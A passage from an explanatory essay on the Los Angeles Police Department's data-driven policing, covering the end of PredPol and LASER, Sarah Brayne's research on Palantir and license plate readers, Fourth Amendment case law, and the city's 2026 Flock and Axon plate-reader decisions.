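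Six months later, in a memo dated April 15, 2020, Moore immediately ended the LAPD's use of PredPol, citing the city's financial crisis, the pandemic and a freeze on new contracts. He called it a hard decision and referred to projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Khan told BuzzFeed News that the real cause was community organizing.

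The financial explanation is plausible but incomplete. In March 2019 the Inspector General reported that the LAPD was getting the software for free, so Moore's projections suggest that the department would soon have had to start paying. The freeze explains why the decision came in April 2020, but not why PredPol was expendable. By then the department had faced two years of organized opposition and still could not show that the software reduced crime. Both probably made PredPol easier to cut, although Moore did not say so.

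The LAPD continued data-driven policing under a framework called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing and published a guidebook in 2020. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020) described the framework as a plan for using the department's existing surveillance systems. The company behind PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers.

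### Brayne's part in the two endings

Brayne's article came out about ten months before the July 2018 hearing, so it could have influenced what followed. Her book came out after the LAPD had ended both programs, so the published version could not have influenced those decisions.

There is no good evidence that the article influenced either decision. The Inspector General discussed the designers' evaluations of LASER and the PredPol trials without naming Brayne. The Inspector General's staff may have come across her article in their literature review, but their findings came from department records, interviews and site visits. The LAPD said it ended LASER's scores because of inconsistent data and PredPol because of money. Neither The Intercept's 2018 article on the coalition's report nor BuzzFeed News's story on the end of PredPol mentions her.

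The coalition has described its campaign as its own work. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop, a speaker named Rahman recalled that the coalition had used public records research and collective study. The documents it obtained also contained information missing from Brayne's article, including the 2017 scoring rule.

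Brayne's work reached the public debate. CNN covered the article in 2017, and The Appeal interviewed her about LASER's points in May 2018, two months before the hearing. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Predictive Policing* lists her article and the coalition's report as key scholarship. When her book came out, The Intercept used it to explain programs that had already ended. The sociologist Forrest Stuart told the magazine that the book was a warning to people who hoped, after the protests of 2020, that better software would make policing fairer.

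### Reform or abolition

Brayne argues that digital records could make officers less reliant on stereotypes and help outsiders "police the police" by revealing patterns that a department might otherwise blame on individual officers. Whether this happens depends on how police use the tools and who controls the data. In the press release *Big data may amplify existing police surveillance practices, study shows* (2017), she said that police were not arresting people on the basis of "pre-crime data", but that the growing files on individuals favored those who were already advantaged.

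"Fundamentally, I believe that data-driven strategies improve policing," Moore said when the Inspector General presented the audit, according to CBS News. The audit provided little evidence that PredPol did so, because the department's data were not good enough to show an improvement.

The coalition wants to abolish policing and considers reform part of the problem. In an essay for the LPE Project, it argues that the LAPD, with help from lawyers and legal academics, used reform to absorb criticism and expand data-driven policing. On this view, better data and closer oversight would make the system more durable.

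PredPol's history supports both sides of the debate. Data from the vehicle locators that the union had resisted later showed that most visits lasted under a minute, which is the kind of check on the police that Brayne hoped for. But nobody used the locators that way until a commission, under outside pressure, ordered it, and the department responded to the audit by planning better tracking. Brayne had also warned in 2017 that a new technology is hard to scale back once it has spread through an institution. Contrary to her warning, the LAPD ended both LASER and PredPol within three years, although it continued to build its policing around data.

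## Palantir and license plate readers

The LAPD kept Palantir's platform and its license plate readers after it dropped LASER and PredPol. Brayne considered these tools a bigger change than the scores or forecasts, because they let police search records of people they had never stopped, arrested or suspected.

### One search across many databases

Before the LAPD adopted Palantir's Gotham platform, an officer investigating someone had to check the person's criminal record, license plate and traffic tickets in three separate systems. Gotham joined these systems. Users "tag" people, cars, phone numbers, addresses and reports, and link related ones. An officer can then start from any of them and see the items linked to it on a map, a timeline or a network diagram. According to the Inspector General, Gotham's data sources ranged from national criminal histories to the department's own field interview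 cards.

During Brayne's fieldwork, the Los Angeles region had more than 1,300 trained Palantir users. New databases were regularly added, many of them built by other organizations for their own purposes. Brayne calls using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for "function creep." She found police already using foreclosure records, electronic toll passes, addresses and usage from utility bills, social media, and data from repossession and collection agencies. They were also working on adding camera feeds from hospitals, universities and pay parking lots, addresses from contact lens rebates, and the names, addresses and phone numbers of people who called Papa John's or Pizza Hut. Her examples cover law enforcement generally, so the LAPD may not have loaded all of this into Palantir.

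Some agencies bought data from companies because private collection faces fewer constitutional limits and reporting requirements. Los Angeles County was also planning a single identification number that would link a person's records from the police, health services, mental health services and child services. County staff told Brayne that the aim was to improve services. The Intercept reported that when she raised possible legal limits on sharing such information, an employee in the county's information office replied that "consent is anachronistic."

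Searching the combined data still required guesswork. The Intercept describes a demonstration in which a Palantir engineer searched for a hypothetical man of average build driving a black four-door sedan. He narrowed 140 million records to 2 million, then to 160,000, and finally to 13 people, whose arrest records he checked. He assumed that the car dated from 2002 to 2005 and that the man was heavy-set, although the description said average build. Either assumption could have excluded the right person. Checking arrest records would then have drawn attention to whichever of the 13 the police already knew. When Brayne asked what happened if the system produced a false positive, the engineer said he didn't know.

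### How relatives and co-workers enter the data

An LAPD officer gave Brayne a real network diagram, and a Palantir employee made an anonymized version for her article. "Guy Cross", a man with a high LASER score, is at the center. Lines connect him to phones, cars, addresses and other people, who might be siblings, lovers, housemates, co-workers or people the police arrested with him.

Brayne calls these people his secondary surveillance network. A co-worker with no police record can enter the data because of a shared workplace, and a relative because of a car registration. The diagram goes only one step out from Cross, but users can extend it as far as they have information. If he had 20 contacts and each had 20 more, a second step could add up to 400 people. Officers can also "autotrack" the network to receive an alert when anyone in it next deals with the police or certain other government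 agencies.

Field interview cards add to these networks too, because officers record a person's companions. One captain told Brayne that it was useful simply to get people "in the system" so that police could link later information to them.

The Cross diagram is good evidence of what the software could do with a person's relationships, but not of how often officers acted on them. Brayne doesn't report how many people were in the platform only because of a connection to someone else, or whether officers stopped anyone because of such a connection.

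### Alerts and repeated searches

Officers could set cell phone alerts for a person, a car or an area inside a boundary drawn on a map, called a "geo-fence". A worker at the region's intelligence center said that before searching a house he could draw a fence around it. He would then learn whether a gang associate lived there, whether a neighbor had a registered gun, or whether a court had issued a warrant for an assault suspect down the street.

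Alerts could also connect crimes that detectives in different divisions were investigating separately. One captain gave the example of robberies at medical marijuana clinics. A detective could ask for every report that mentioned such a clinic, a robbery and a suspect who was "male, black, six foot," which might reveal a series nobody had noticed. But the description fits thousands of men in Los Angeles, so a match between two reports would be weak evidence that the same man committed both robberies.

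Searches also became data. A detective showed Brayne that when he looked up a name in one national system, he could see how many times other users had searched for it. He reasoned that police would not keep looking up someone who was doing nothing wrong. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," he said. According to The Intercept, the person he was looking up was a juvenile.

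The detective's inference is unsound because the count also depends on how often a person meets the police. Brayne saw officers run the plates of law-abiding drivers waiting at traffic lights, in case something came up. If six officers stop a boy on the same corner and each looks him up, a seventh may assume that each had a separate reason to suspect him. This is the same feedback loop as in LASER, but without a scoring rule that an auditor could examine.

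### What the plate readers record

A license plate reader photographs every passing plate and records the time and location. The LAPD had readers on police cars and at fixed points such as intersections. Each took one picture of the plate and another of the car. Police could add readings from private companies, including those collected by repossession agents' cameras.

Police can compare new readings with "heat lists" of stolen or wanted cars, which requires no long-term storage. But Brayne found that the most common use was to store the readings for future investigations. Readings collected over time can reveal a driver's habits. One analyst noticed that a person of interest often parked near the same intersection at night, and concluded that he probably lived or hid nearby.

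Police used Palantir to investigate thefts of copper wire from three places in the city. They drew a radius around each place, set a time window around each theft, and searched for plates that license plate readers had recorded at all three. According to Brayne, they found the car involved this way.

This method is strong because it requires three matches. Suppose a city has two million cars, and readers record 1,000 of them near each theft. If people drove at random, the chance that even one innocent car would appear at all three sites would be about 1 in 4,000. But real drivers follow routes, and a delivery van could easily pass all three. The police also had to assume that the thieves used the same car each time, and they chose the distances and time windows themselves. A wider search would have picked up more innocent drivers, while a narrower one might have missed the thieves.

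In one case a sergeant described to Brayne, someone had left a body in a remote spot near a tourist attraction that had a plate reader. The police estimated when this happened and found three plates from that period, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, a city just south of Los Angeles. The sergeant said they assumed the Compton car was the most likely to be involved. They looked up its registered owner and found his name in CalGang, the state's gang database, which listed him in a gang at war with the victim's. They used this to get a search warrant, searched the car for trace evidence and arrested him.

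The license plate reader gave the police three leads in a place with few witnesses, and the police chose which to pursue first. Starting with the local car was sensible because tourists drive in from other states, but a killer could also have come from Utah or avoided the reader altogether. Brayne's account does not mention any check on the other two drivers.

The gang entry mattered because it gave the police a motive, but such entries could be false. In 2020 prosecutors charged six LAPD officers with falsifying interview cards and wrongly labeling people as gang members, according to the Free Speech Project's *Documents reveal LAPD tracks individuals' social media handles, email accounts*. In the Compton case, the search of the car may have produced independent evidence, but Brayne doesn't report what the police found or whether a court convicted the man.

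### Searches before a warrant

In her legal argument, Brayne writes that "files are lying in wait": the police already have the stored data when suspicion arises, so they can look back at what a person did before anyone suspected them.

Brayne thinks existing law deals badly with data surveillance in two respects. Privacy statutes such as the Privacy Act of 1974 mostly control how agencies collect data, and do little about function creep, the later use of that data for other purposes. Courts applying the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, usually examine one encounter at a time, while data surveillance is continuous. Plate readings, network diagrams and risk scores can together reveal as much as a search that once needed a warrant, but she argues that because each is legal alone, using them together is legal too.

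She also wanted courts to reconsider the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's decisions in *United States v. Miller* (1976), about bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about dialed phone numbers. Brayne's article misdates *Miller* to 1939, the year of an unrelated gun case with the same name.

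The year after her article came out, the Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company without a warrant. The court ruled, five to four, that obtaining seven days or more of such records was a search and generally required a warrant, even though a company held them. The majority was troubled that police could retrace almost anyone's movements. The ruling supports Brayne's view that stored location data need more protection. It also weakens her claim that combining forms of surveillance is legal if each is legal alone, since the court objected to the detailed record that many locations produced together.

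*Carpenter* does not clearly cover plate readers. A phone goes almost everywhere with its owner, while a reader records only the cars that pass it. The majority also said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts decided that four cameras on two bridges revealed too little for their use to count as a search, but that using a network with enough cameras could count as one. California courts do not have to follow that decision, but under its reasoning the copper search would probably be legal without a warrant because it covered three places for short periods. Working out where someone slept, as the analyst did, would come closer to requiring a warrant.

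The Court also did not decide in *Carpenter* whether police may buy data. The officers in that case had used court orders to make the phone company hand over its records, so the ruling does not resolve Brayne's concern about commercial data.

### Unequal capture and avoidance

Plate readers record every passing car, but they do not cover all neighborhoods equally. Brayne says police place them according to crime statistics and so collect more readings of people who live in high-crime areas. This placement makes sense for finding stolen cars, but it also makes innocent residents of those areas more likely to turn up in later searches than innocent people elsewhere. Secondary networks have the same problem, since they start with people the police already have on file.

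Brayne also worries that people will avoid institutions if the police can use their records. Her earlier paper, *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), used two large national surveys and found that people who had been stopped by police, arrested or imprisoned were less likely than others to deal with hospitals, banks, schools and formal employers, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to take part in civic or religious groups, which suggests that they were not just withdrawing from public life. This doesn't prove that fear of surveillance was the reason, and the surveys could not test the effect of Palantir.

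In one example from the fieldwork, the police used a plate reader outside an emergency room to identify people connected to victims. A sergeant explained that friends or relatives often dropped off an injured person and sped away. Some of them may have been useful witnesses, but the police could add them to a victim's network without any other evidence linking them to a crime. If people learned about the reader, some might hesitate to drive a wounded friend to the hospital, though Brayne does not report any cases of this.

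### Support and dissent inside the LAPD

Officers who liked the platform mostly talked about solving cases. "They catch bad guys during every training class," one sergeant told Brayne. Supporters valued being able to connect crimes across the city. Without the readers, for example, someone would have had to notice the same car at three sites to link the copper thefts.

The objections came from several levels of the department. A civilian employee doubted that the LAPD should add consumer information or everyone's Twitter feed, and complained that it kept collecting more data in the hope that "something good will just happen." A sergeant said the department's data analysis center "looks bitching, but it's worthless." Another employee compared the detectives' case management system to a pimple stuck on top of everything else. A captain called predictions about individuals "a civil liberties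 nightmare" and refused to use them, but his division adopted them after he left.

These opinions are hard to weigh against each other because supporters remembered searches that had worked, and nobody gave Brayne a count of the searches that had wasted time or pointed to the wrong person.

### Palantir after the fieldwork

In 2020 BuzzFeed News published training manuals for two eight-hour Palantir courses. The courses taught LAPD officers to search for people by name, race, gender, gang, tattoos, scars, friends and family. One exercise had officers import Verizon phone records, including the locations of cell towers. Under *Carpenter*, police now generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past locations from such records.

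According to an LAPD document obtained by BuzzFeed News, almost 5,000 people had Palantir accounts, about half the number of sworn officers. In 2016 they ran 60,000 searches in support of more than 10,000 cases, an average of about one search per account per month. The platform had spread widely since Brayne counted 1,300 trained users, but many account holders probably used it rarely.

Purchase orders for Palantir upgrades and licenses ranged from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. In 2014, the department paid $2.9 million for an update that included software for organizing plate readings. Federal counterterrorism grants covered some of the cost. Techdirt's *Palantir Presentations Show How The LAPD Is Able To Turn Tons Of Garbage Data Into Ineffective Policing* (2020) reports that the mayor's office paid for Palantir in 2015 and 2016 with money from a Federal Emergency Management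 Agency program meant to help cities prevent and respond to terrorism.

The LAPD continued to use the platform under Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, the framework that replaced its earlier programs. Brayne told BuzzFeed News that she tentatively saw the new framework as "a rhetorical shift rather than a meaningful shift in practice." According to records published in 2021 by the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, the department's CompStat division was responsible for Palantir training and support. It is unclear whether the LAPD still uses Palantir in 2026, or how much it would be paying.

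### From the state audit to the Flock contract

In February 2020 the California State Auditor reported that the LAPD had stored 320 million plate images. About 99.9% showed cars that were not on any list of wanted vehicles when photographed. The LAPD also had no specific policy for its plate readers, although state law had required one since 2016. BuzzFeed News reported one billion images in the Palantir platform. That figure is probably higher because dozens of other agencies had agreed to share their readings with the LAPD.

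LAPD and Palantir employees often told Brayne that only people with criminal justice contact were in the system. She cited plate readers as a counterexample, and the audit supports her by showing that they produced a very large number of records. But the auditor counted images, not people, so we can't tell from the figures how many drivers had never dealt with the police.

The department later added cameras from Flock Safety, a private company that owned the cameras and charged the LAPD for access. The cameras recorded a car's make, model and color as well as its plate, and Flock deleted the data after seven to 30 days, according to ABC7's *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract* (2026). That is much shorter than the five years of readings BuzzFeed News described in 2020.

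The LAPD let its three-year Flock contract expire on July 11, 2026, because of concerns about how others might use the data. Immigrant rights groups feared that federal agencies could obtain it for immigration enforcement. The department said it had not used the cameras to help with such enforcement, but this did not address the concern that Flock might share the data itself. The LAPD began negotiating a new contract that would give the city ownership of the data and bar Flock from sharing it with outsiders, according to Officer magazine's *LAPD Seeks New Flock Safety Deal After Data-Sharing Concerns* (2026). These terms would restrict how the data could be used after it was collected, an issue Brayne thought privacy law had neglected.

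On July 14 the Police Commission suspended deployment of Flock's 138 cameras and approved the recommendations of a 98-page Inspector General's report on plate readers. MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026) reports that the Inspector General wanted no new cameras or contracts until the city had gathered public input and reassessed its vendors. If the program continued, the commission would have to approve every contract, and the LAPD would have to audit access to the data each year. The LAPD would also need a standard way to record traffic stops that began with an alert, since poor records of why officers stopped people had already made LASER hard to evaluate.

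Over two months in 2025, alerts from the readers led to 68 stops, 74 arrests and the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles. Commander Randy Goddard called the readers "a proven public safety tool." The figures are good evidence that the readers help police find stolen cars, though some would have turned up anyway. An alert only requires checking a plate against a list as the car passes, so the figures are not evidence for keeping millions of other readings.

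The pause on new arrangements was short. By September 23, a pilot program with plate readers from Axon, another police technology company, had won approval (*LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council*, 2026). The City Council delayed the pilot in October to review privacy protections (*Los Angeles Delays LAPD License Plate Reader Pilot Program Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). On October 27, the council voted 9 to 6 to veto it, but a veto needed ten votes, so the program went ahead (Rainey, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*, 2026).
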